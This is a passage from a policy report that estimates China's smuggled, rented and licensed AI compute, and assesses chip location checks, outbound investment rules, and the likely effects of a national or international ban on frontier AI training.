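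Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on prosecutors or journalists. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons and not every server contains AI chips.

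The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's recent B300 chips through unprotected monitoring pages with Chinese internet addresses. Lava cautioned that the chips might be elsewhere, since traffic to another country can pass through China. Nvidia replied that the diversion in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent" and called smuggling "a nonfactor". But court cases don't include smuggling that investigators missed. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is only about 3% of the world's AI compute, but roughly a third of the compute inside China.

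### How much training the smuggled chips could do

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 7,900 H100s running for a year at 40% of peak speed. The low end of Epoch AI's range is therefore enough chips for about 37 such runs a year, and the high end is enough for about 200.

Nuclear accountants would consider this a very large loss. If 7,900 H100-equivalents counted as one significant quantity, the gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates would be about 166 significant quantities. Even with the poor measurements at the plutonium plant in the earlier example, only 29 could go missing unnoticed.

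But the comparison exaggerates the loss in some ways. The figure of 10²⁶ FLOP is a round number, and no particular danger begins there. Besides smuggled chips, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents that it had bought legally or made itself. Smuggled chips also end up with many buyers. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 to 300 at a time. A large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so it is hard to estimate from the total how many such runs anyone could carry out.

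In other ways the comparison understates the problem. A country can use a kilogram of plutonium in only one bomb, but a chip that arrived in 2024 can train one model after another until it wears out, and better methods let it do more each year. Nuclear inspectors also start from a declared stock and look for what is missing, but nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips, so researchers use the cases that come to light to estimate how many are missing.

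### The estimate for rented chips

The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that foreign cloud companies supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. It gave this figure without a calculation in November 2026, in its introduction to a discussion of the new American rule on renting chips.

Epoch AI's figures imply that about 1.86 million H100-equivalents were inside China at the end of 2025. If those were three-fifths of the total, as estimated, the total would be 3.1 million.

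| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | 1.2 million | 39% |
| Smuggled (Epoch AI's median) | 0.66 million | 21% |
| Rented abroad (implied by ChinaTalk's share) | 1.24 million | 40% |

On these numbers, Chinese companies rent almost twice as much compute as smugglers have brought in. This comparison is rough, because it combines a share from November 2026 with a figure for the stock eleven months earlier, and any error in Epoch AI's figures carries over. Epoch AI's third and ChinaTalk's two-fifths cannot be added together, because Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its total. Including them lowers the smuggled share from a third to about a fifth.

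Renting chips has left much less public evidence than smuggling them. Renting was generally legal until the November rule, so there were no indictments to estimate amounts from. Cloud companies know who their customers are but rarely publish that information. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs to make sellers identify their customers, because otherwise it can't know how China uses compute.

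For a government that wants control, a rented chip is still better than a smuggled one. The data centre's operator can measure how much a customer uses and cut the customer off, and the host country's police can visit. None of this is possible once a chip is in a Chinese company's own building. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies would respond to the new rule by renting in Northern Virginia instead of Malaysia, because the rule doesn't apply inside the United States. China would then have the same compute, but American officials could more easily observe and interrupt its use.

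### Licensed chips that mostly did not arrive

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. All three companies are on a Pentagon list of businesses with alleged military backing.

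The approved chips were Nvidia's H200 and a comparable chip from AMD. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so delivering them all would have added more compute than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled up to the end of 2025.

Almost none of the licensed chips had reached China by the middle of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports from a congressional hearing that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February. In May, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the chips but had received none. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that deliveries amounted to "a very small quantity of chips" (Forkast, 2026). The committee's records mark several approved orders as "not shipped", according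 to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026), and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China.

Between 2024 and April 2025, China legally imported almost $18 billion of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules at the time. These chips were equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The United States then began requiring a licence for the H20, and the *Financial Times* found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China over the next three months. According to Epoch AI, black-market demand seemed to fall when the United States lifted the restriction in July 2025. Legal sales and smuggling are therefore partly substitutes. A stricter rule reduces China's total supply by less than the legal sales it stops, and a looser rule may take some business from smugglers.

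Tang and Tran (2026) doubt the argument for licensing, which is that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American chips if they can buy them. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, they conclude that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term without changing China's drive to replace American technology.

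### What investigators knew about Megaspeed and Supermicro

Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling because it imported more Nvidia chips than were found in its data centres. It imported at least 136,000 between 2023 and November 2025, for about $4.6 billion, according to the Bloomberg investigation on which Epoch AI relies. Nvidia's own survey of the data centres found about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled but allows that none of them may have reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating the company criminally but has not charged it, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Megaspeed also rented much of its equipment to Alibaba, so it could have supplied China with both rented and smuggled compute.

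Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments that is unusually precise about when officials acted.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | US authorities open an investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to the company |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce blacklists Megaspeed and six other companies |

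In the seventeen months between Nvidia's decision and the government's, other suppliers could still sell to Megaspeed under the ordinary rules. Commerce acted about two weeks after news broke that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that a Republican senator and the Treasury Secretary criticised the delay. The government justified the listing by the risk of diversion and did not claim to have proved any. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, report that one of the six other companies is a Singaporean unit of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips.

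Singapore has also investigated. *The Nvidia Affair*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, says the authorities found that the former executive had given inaccurate information, but did not find enough evidence of an offence. They also complained of limited help from the United States.

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that employees sold servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that couldn't have stored or used so many, and that brokers then sent most of them to China. In the indictment, they trace $510 million worth to China, all from April and May 2025. Officials had put shipments to the company on hold long before the case became public. A broker has since pleaded guilty. In an older, much smaller case, a plea agreement covers 1,776 H100s that prosecutors believe reached China.

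New smuggling cases keep appearing. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 over exports of B300 chips. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that US authorities arrested a man on 1 October and accused him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. Because one case can reveal years of earlier shipments, Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chips than for many other kinds of smuggled goods. However, investigators usually learn about the chips after they have gone, and nobody has reported recovering large numbers of them.

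### South-East Asia's imports and the agency that watches them

Chip imports moved to South-East Asia as controls on China tightened. Taiwan exported $3.4 million worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2023 and $1.87 billion worth in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia ranked third, fourth, fifth and eighth in the world for AI chip imports relative to the size of their economies, and that they had in effect taken over China's demand.

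The statistics don't measure how much of this equipment moved on to China. Some of it serves American cloud companies and local customers, and some is for rent to Chinese companies. Buyers in early 2025 also had reason to hurry because the AI Diffusion Rule was about to limit Malaysia's imports. McGuire expects the new licence requirement for these countries to push smugglers elsewhere, and wants the American government to be told about every purchase of several hundred million dollars or more, wherever the buyer is.

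Feldgoise told Tavenner that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for diverted chips among the legitimate ones using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' admissions of their own violations, and visits to buyers abroad. Most AI chips are made outside the United States, so American customs officers never see them. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at each sale. The agency aims to break up large smuggling rings, since nobody expects it to stop every shipment.

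Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as "extremely constrained" and says this has made it almost impossible to crack down on smuggling. Members of Congress seem to agree that the agency needs more people, and Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports on bills to give it more staff and money. The November rule adds to its duties by also making it responsible for what Chinese customers rent from data centres outside the United States.

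A bigger budget might not have made the agency act sooner, though. Commerce added no company to its blacklist between October 2025 and November 2026, and Reuters reported in June that the government was holding off on listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. McGuire says the current administration had not been enforcing the anti-smuggling rules it inherited. McGuire worked for the previous administration, which wrote those rules, but the 13-month gap supports the criticism. Investigators had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, so officials knew enough to consider listing the company well before they listed it.

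### Checking where a chip is

CSET researchers compared five ways to locate an exported chip: in-person visits, sending chips in for inspection, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person visits and ping-based location verification, a kind of geolocation, met all four criteria.

A ping check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip can be at most

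200 × 5 / 2 = 500 km

away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can make a chip answer late but can't make a signal travel faster, so a distant chip can't pass as a near one as long as the answer really comes from that chip. A slow answer proves less, because an overloaded network also causes delays.

A location check works only if the reply comes from the right chip, and existing designs rely on a secret key stored in the chip to prove this. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, and their method was up to 100% accurate in small tests. A smuggler could also disconnect a chip, but the missing replies would give investigators a reason to look for it.

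Location checks can't detect rented access, because a chip in Malaysia rented to a company in Beijing is still where its owner declared it to be. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this objection, and adds that interpreting the data would take a huge infrastructure and international cooperation that doesn't exist. The infrastructure objection is weaker for a ping check, which needs some trusted servers and suitable software on the chips but no permanent tracking.

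Ping checks could run purely as software and would probably be fairly cheap to introduce, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about costs and smuggling, and visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still recommend follow-up visits to find out why a chip has stopped responding.

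Even a few visits can expose a large diversion if inspectors have a list of the chips that should be there. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, an inspector who picked ten from the list at random and looked for them would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 were missing, the inspector would have to look for about 3,100 to have a 90% chance. Such checks would therefore push smugglers towards smaller, more scattered diversions, which cost more to organise.

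A congressional committee approved a bill in March 2026 that would make location checks compulsory, but Nvidia is introducing its own requirement first. It announced on 30 November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must install its location software, Fleet Intelligence. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the software covers over 100,000 chips so far, which is probably about 1% of the world's AI compute or less. Nvidia also plans to inspect sites in person, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has not announced any penalties. Nvidia also has a commercial reason not to check too thoroughly, because it would lose any customers it had to drop.

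### Whether leaky controls are worth having

CNAS argued in 2023 that controls are useful even if smugglers get past them, because smuggling costs money. Later prices support this. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a buyer gets as little as half the compute for the same money. Buyers wouldn't pay so much if they had a good alternative. In 2024, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip, and about a million Nvidia chips entered China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In December 2025, the chair of the House China Select Committee cited a report that even DeepSeek had to rely on smuggled chips to train its models.

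Critics can answer that China got the chips anyway. Its companies have produced models that trail the leaders by a few months, and enough chips have been smuggled in for dozens of large training runs. Renting weakened the controls further by giving Chinese companies another way to use the chips.

One way to weigh these arguments is to convert chips into time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year, doubling China's compute is worth one year. Smuggling raised the amount inside China from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to between 1.49 and 2.8 million, which is worth

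log₂(1.49 / 1.2) to log₂(2.8 / 1.2) years,

or about 4 to 15 months. Renting on the scale that ChinaTalk suggests would be worth another nine months. These figures are upper limits for any single project, because no Chinese developer could use all the country's chips at once.

A leak worth 4 to 15 months is serious if the controls are meant to delay a dangerous ability, but less so if they are meant to keep China's total compute well below America's. Even with the smuggled chips, China had only about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting what it rented. It is uncertain how much of that gap is due to the controls, because American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones anyway.

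## Evidence on whether national controls stop large investments

A few people with a few chips can look for better training methods almost anywhere, but building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes money, electricity and chips on a scale that few countries can supply. Laws in those countries could therefore stop the largest projects even if research continued elsewhere. No country has banned frontier AI, so any estimate of a ban's effect has to start from where the money and chips are now and how investors responded to milder laws.

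### The cost of a frontier project

A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Many universities could afford that. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost about $6.4 billion and holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024. If that pace continued, a company that matched the largest site today and then stopped building would have a quarter of the largest site's computing power in 14 months.

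Most of this investment comes from American companies. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with $720–740 billion planned for the full year. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027. That is twice what Rhodium Group, in *Examining China's AI Financing*, expects 13 large Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

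How far China is behind depends on what one counts.

| Measure | United States | China | China relative to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies, 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | Over $750 billion | $100 billion | 13% |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% of the world total | About 10% | 14% |
| AI data-centre investment, 2026 (Rhodium Group) | About $800 billion | $139 billion | 17% |
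| Venture capital in all sectors, second quarter of 2026 (KPMG) | $144.9 billion | $35.1 billion | 24% |
| All AI spending, 2026 (China Finance 40 Forum) | $840 billion | $220 billion | 26% |
| Data-centre capacity, mid-2025 (Goldman Sachs) | Not given | Not given | 60% |

The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) describes an estimate by the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank. The Chinese total includes $60 billion for training and running models. Some of that probably pays for the use of servers already counted as capital spending, so the estimate may count the same chips twice.

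Goldman Sachs, quoted in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, gives two better reasons to think company spending understates China's effort: data centres are much cheaper to build there, and the state directs a large part of the spending. The government plans to invest 2 trillion yuan in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, or about $60 billion a year. If Rhodium Group's total includes none of that, adding it raises China's spending from 17% to about 25% of the American level. The 60% figure is less useful because a data centre full of ordinary servers adds to capacity but can't train a frontier model.

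The remaining 18% of AI computing power has gone to other countries. The research institute Stanford HAI (2026) estimates the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so these countries have roughly three million, enough for several hundred training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Quite a few countries could host a run of that size, though very few could host a project as large as Colossus 2.

American law could also cover many of the chips abroad, because five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Developers outside the United States and China have so far accounted for very little frontier training compute, according to a chart on Dror Poleg's website based on Epoch AI's list of notable models.

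Even the richest companies now need outside money. Rhodium Group calculates that the free cash flow (cash left after running costs and investment) of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They borrowed $163 billion in those six months. Banks and bondholders would be unlikely to lend such sums for an openly illegal project.

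Chinese developers have less money to invest. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kommersant's *Деньги в поисках интеллекта* (2026), which would pay for about one Horinger. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the same quarter.

### American limits on investing in Chinese AI

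The closest thing to a test of investment controls is the American programme on outbound investment, which began with the U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*. Since 2 January 2025 it has applied to Americans who invest in Chinese companies working on chips, quantum technology or AI. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they may not invest in a company that develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁴ if it is trained mainly on biological sequences. They also may not invest in the development of AI intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance. For other models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, they may invest but must notify the Treasury.

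An American fund therefore could not buy a 10% stake in a Shanghai start-up that was training a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It could buy the same stake in a start-up that used 10²⁴ FLOP for a translation service, but it would have to notify the Treasury. If the start-up used only 10²² FLOP, the fund could buy the stake without notifying anyone.

The Treasury doesn't approve deals one by one, so investors have to work out for themselves whether a deal is allowed. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) lists exceptions for publicly traded shares and for stakes of up to $2 million in some funds. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. That number is weak evidence about deterrence either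 way, because a fund that drops a forbidden deal files no notification.

In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law with the COINS Act, which lasts seven years and extends it to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The implementing rules that the Treasury proposed in October 2026 would drop the FLOP thresholds and forbid investment in any covered company that develops an AI system of any size. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that a company would count as a developer even if it only built a product on somebody else's model, so the ban would probably cover most Chinese companies that sell anything with AI in it.

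The Treasury's reason is that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". Falling compute needs are part of that problem, which any agreement with a FLOP limit would also face. The Treasury can avoid the problem by forbidding nearly all of these deals, because the American economy loses little without them. A government that applied such a broad rule to its own AI industry would shut most of it down.

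The new rules are not yet in force. Comments are due on 7 December 2026, and the statute calls for final rules by 13 March 2027, according to K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). The existing rules still apply, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026). The proposed penalty is a fine of up to the greater of $250,000 or twice the value of the deal, and the Treasury could also force the investor to sell.

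China has also begun to restrict American investment in its technology companies. The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money* cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese planning officials told several companies, including Moonshot and TikTok's owner ByteDance, to refuse American funding. They did so after Meta announced that it was buying Manus, a Singapore-registered start-up with Chinese founders, for $2 billion. The European Commission took a weaker step in January 2025, when it asked member states to review their companies' investments abroad since 2021 in chips, AI and quantum technology. This was a request for information and did not block any investments.

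None of these rules limits what investors may build at home. They can show whether investors stop moving money across a border when a government forbids it, but not what would happen to Colossus 2 if the United States made it illegal.

### Why foreign money left Chinese start-ups

The foreign share of Chinese venture capital fell sharply, but mostly before the American rule took effect. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023. Money.bg's *Китай ще блокира американския капитал за своите AI пионери* puts the foreign share at 10% by the end of 2025, and the American share at under 2% early that year, down from over 20% until 2018. More than three quarters of the fall in the foreign share had therefore happened by 2023, and President Biden did not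 sign the order behind the rule until August of that year.

The order may still have hastened the end. Wang writes that many firms split off their Chinese branches or left China because they expected the rule. But they also had other reasons. The Chinese government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021, then acted against other internet companies and forced the ride-hailing company DiDi off the New York Stock Exchange. An American law also threatened to delist Chinese companies over their audits. Most start-ups had hoped to list in New York, and their investors expected to get their money back that way.

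Private-equity investment in China collapsed too, and a rule about three technologies can't explain that, because private equity invests in all kinds of companies. Dünya's *Özel sermaye devleri Çin’de frene bastı* tracked ten of the world's largest private-equity firms. They made about 12 investments in mainland China in 2021, two in 2024, three in 2025 and none in the first seven months of 2026. Investors had money for Asia but preferred Japan, India and Australia. Blackstone, Bain Capital and EQT recently raised a combined $39.2 billion for new Asian funds. In 2025 none of the ten firms announced the complete sale of a Chinese investment.

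National totals can't separate the rule's effect from other causes of a fall in investment. A better test would compare Chinese AI start-ups with Chinese start-ups in fields the rule doesn't cover, such as restaurants or toys, and American investors with European ones, before and after August 2023. If American investment in AI fell faster than both European investment in AI and American investment in the other fields, the rule would be the likely cause.

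Chinese AI companies still found money elsewhere. They raised more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half*. Rhodium Group figures in World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國* show that Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan in eight months of 2026, compared with about 9 billion in 2025. That comparison exaggerates the increase, because only the 2026 figure includes shares sold on the stock market. Such sales are also a gap in the American rule, because Americans may still buy listed shares. A start-up that can't take their money while it is private can take it by going public.

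The stock market is not a dependable source of funding. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports that MiniMax and Zhipu shares have fallen to roughly a tenth of their highest price. Investors in American companies are also getting nervous. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) cites a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a spending cut within six months. If AI investment drops in 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell whether a new control contributed.

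### Two economic studies

Two economics studies provide cleaner evidence, one on how companies respond to export controls and the other on how investors respond to regulation, but neither is about banning a technology.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares American companies whose Chinese customers came under US export controls with other American companies. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones that the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced them with customers at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers' market value fell by about $130 billion in total, and they borrowed less from banks, earned less and employed fewer people.

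So companies sometimes go further than the law requires, presumably because customers who resemble the forbidden ones seem risky. A control on AI investment might therefore stop more than its wording covers. But the study measures the suppliers' losses and doesn't show whether their former customers got the goods elsewhere. A company with enough at stake may instead try to keep selling, as Nvidia did when it redesigned its chips more than once for China. Losses of this size also give companies a reason to lobby against the controls.

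In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018, when the EU's main privacy law, which is unrelated to security, took effect. Relative to American start-ups, European ones closed 17.6% fewer deals a week, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller. If both estimates hold, the total raised fell by about half (0.824 × 0.604 ≈ 0.5). In later work, they found that the effect was larger when the lead investor was in another country.

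That is a large effect for a law that banned no product and gave companies two years to prepare. A criminal ban on frontier training should deter investors far more. However, the comparison can't separate money that investors withheld from money they moved to American start-ups, and moved money would count twice, as a European loss and an American gain. This is the main difficulty in applying the result to AI, because a ban in one country might only shift investment to another. The study also covers small deals over a short period. A venture fund can put its next $5 million in another country within weeks, but a half-built data centre and its power supply can't be moved that quickly.

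### Chinese money and Chinese chips

In China the state replaced much of the foreign money. Wang reports that state-owned capital supplied 82% of new commitments to venture funds in 2024, when private fundraising was very weak. Government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, have raised 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in commitments over two decades. Up to 2023, nearly a quarter of their money went to AI-related companies.

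Start-ups receive less than these commitments suggest. Money.bg reports that about half of the money in the guidance funds sits unused because of strict conditions, and Rhodium Group expects new state investment to favour chips over the companies that train frontier models. *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) quotes Rhodium's Logan Wright as saying that financing "will be probably more decisive" than access to chips in the long run. That may be right for private companies, but it seems doubtful for a project the government badly wanted, since $100 billion is half a per cent of China's annual output of roughly $20 trillion.

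Critics argue that export controls speed up the development of China's own chip industry, and the timing sometimes fits. In January 2025, days after the United States tightened its chip rules, China set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports Huawei's claim that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American limits. But China's main chip fund had already received 138.7 billion yuan in its first round and 204 billion in 2019, before the broad controls of 2022, so much of the investment would probably have happened anyway.

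Chinese output is also still very small next to Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. AI chips need a special fast memory that China makes in small quantities. Epoch AI forecasts that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei added smuggled memory equal to ten times its domestic supply, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's.

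An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that China's own chip production could not match the computing power of three million imported H200s before 2028 or 2029. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies illicitly got TSMC to make millions of chips, so some of the chips counted as Chinese also came from abroad.

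Even a small share of Nvidia's output can be a lot of computing power. At 40% of their peak speed, Horinger's chips could do about 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, enough for ten training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. Export controls have probably kept China well behind the United States, but they have not kept it below any fixed level that anyone has proposed as dangerous.

### What a criminal ban might do

Aaron Scher, in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that effort on frontier AI would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level if an international agreement made the work a crime. Scher's reasons are that most people and companies obey the law, investors would pull out, and the work would carry a stigma. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is. It is not based on a model or data set.

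The European privacy study makes a large fall in private investment plausible. The rarity of genome-edited births is also consistent with such a fall. But most scientists thought that technique was unsafe, whereas many AI researchers are eager to build better models and are highly paid to do so.

The guess also assumes that nearly every country takes part. Suppose that countries with a share *s* of the world's effort pass a ban, that a fraction *c* of their effort survives it, and that other countries carry on as before. The effort left in the world is then

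*s* × *c* + (1 − *s*).

With Epoch AI's shares of computing power standing in for effort, this gives:

| Countries with a ban | If 1% survives | If 5% survives | If 10% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (72%) | 29% | 32% | 35% |
| United States and China (82%) | 19% | 22% | 26% |
| All countries | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The countries outside the ban matter more than how well the ban works in the countries that adopt it. Their share of computing power probably overstates their role, since developers there train hardly any frontier models and the United States could cut off their supply of new chips. But their role would grow if researchers and money moved there.

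Cutting research effort to 1% might not cut progress to 1%, because researchers often duplicate one another's work and the least promising projects would probably stop first. If progress grew with the square root of effort, 10% of the effort would give 32% of the progress, and 1% would give 10%. A year's progress at full effort would then take between three and ten years, instead of the 10 to 100 years it would take if progress fell in proportion to effort.

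How the remaining researchers are organised also matters. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. One per cent of 20,000 is 200, enough to staff a capable laboratory if one government employed them all. They would achieve much less if they worked in forty groups of five that had to hide from the police.

### If only the United States paused

*An International Agreement* estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, the pause would last until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

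Six months is close to the lag that the UK's AI Security Institute measured for Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, and longer than the 93 days that Raschka found in December. But the time gained when a leader stops can be longer than the lag, because a follower keeps up partly by learning from the leader's papers and model outputs. Once the leader stops, the follower has no new ones to learn from. If it then advanced at half its earlier speed, closing a six-month gap would take a year.

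The effect on later progress may be larger. Suppose some dangerous ability is two years beyond today's frontier at the leader's usual speed, and the follower starts six months behind and advances at *v* times that speed. It reaches the ability after

(0.5 + 2) / *v* years.

If the follower works as fast as the leader had worked, this takes 2.5 years, so the pause gains six months. At 60% of the leader's speed, it takes 4.2 years and the pause gains more than two years. If the follower is 25% faster, it takes two years and the pause gains nothing.

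Chinese developers would have far less computing power than the American companies that had stopped, which is a reason to expect a low *v*. But they could go faster if American researchers joined them, or if American companies rented them chips left idle by the pause. The remote-access rule of November 2026 would not prevent such rentals inside the United States. So the six-month figure could be too low or too high, depending largely on what the United States did with its chips during the pause.

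### Projects that governments pay for

Laws on private investment don't apply to a government that wants to build frontier AI itself. It needs no venture capital or customers, and it won't arrest its own staff for doing the work. Scher lists a secret national project first among the likely violators, ahead of known companies and rogue academics. Private funding could therefore collapse, as Scher expects, while the most dangerous project still went ahead.

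How well a government could hide a project depends on its size. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts and $79,000 for each H100-equivalent. At those rates:

| Project | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year | 7,900 | 17 megawatts | $0.6 billion |
| Horinger | 81,000 | 170 megawatts | $6.4 billion |
| A copy of Colossus 2 with Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 2,400 megawatts | $91 billion |

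Many governments could pay for the smallest of these, and it would look like any other medium-sized data centre. A copy of Colossus 2 would need as much power as two large nuclear reactors produce and a large share of Huawei's current chip output. Other countries would almost certainly notice it. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images, including images of its cooling equipment.

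Satellite images can't show what a data centre is computing. A government could therefore run a secret project inside a publicly known site, such as Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

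## Designs for checking an AI agreement, and what governments have accepted

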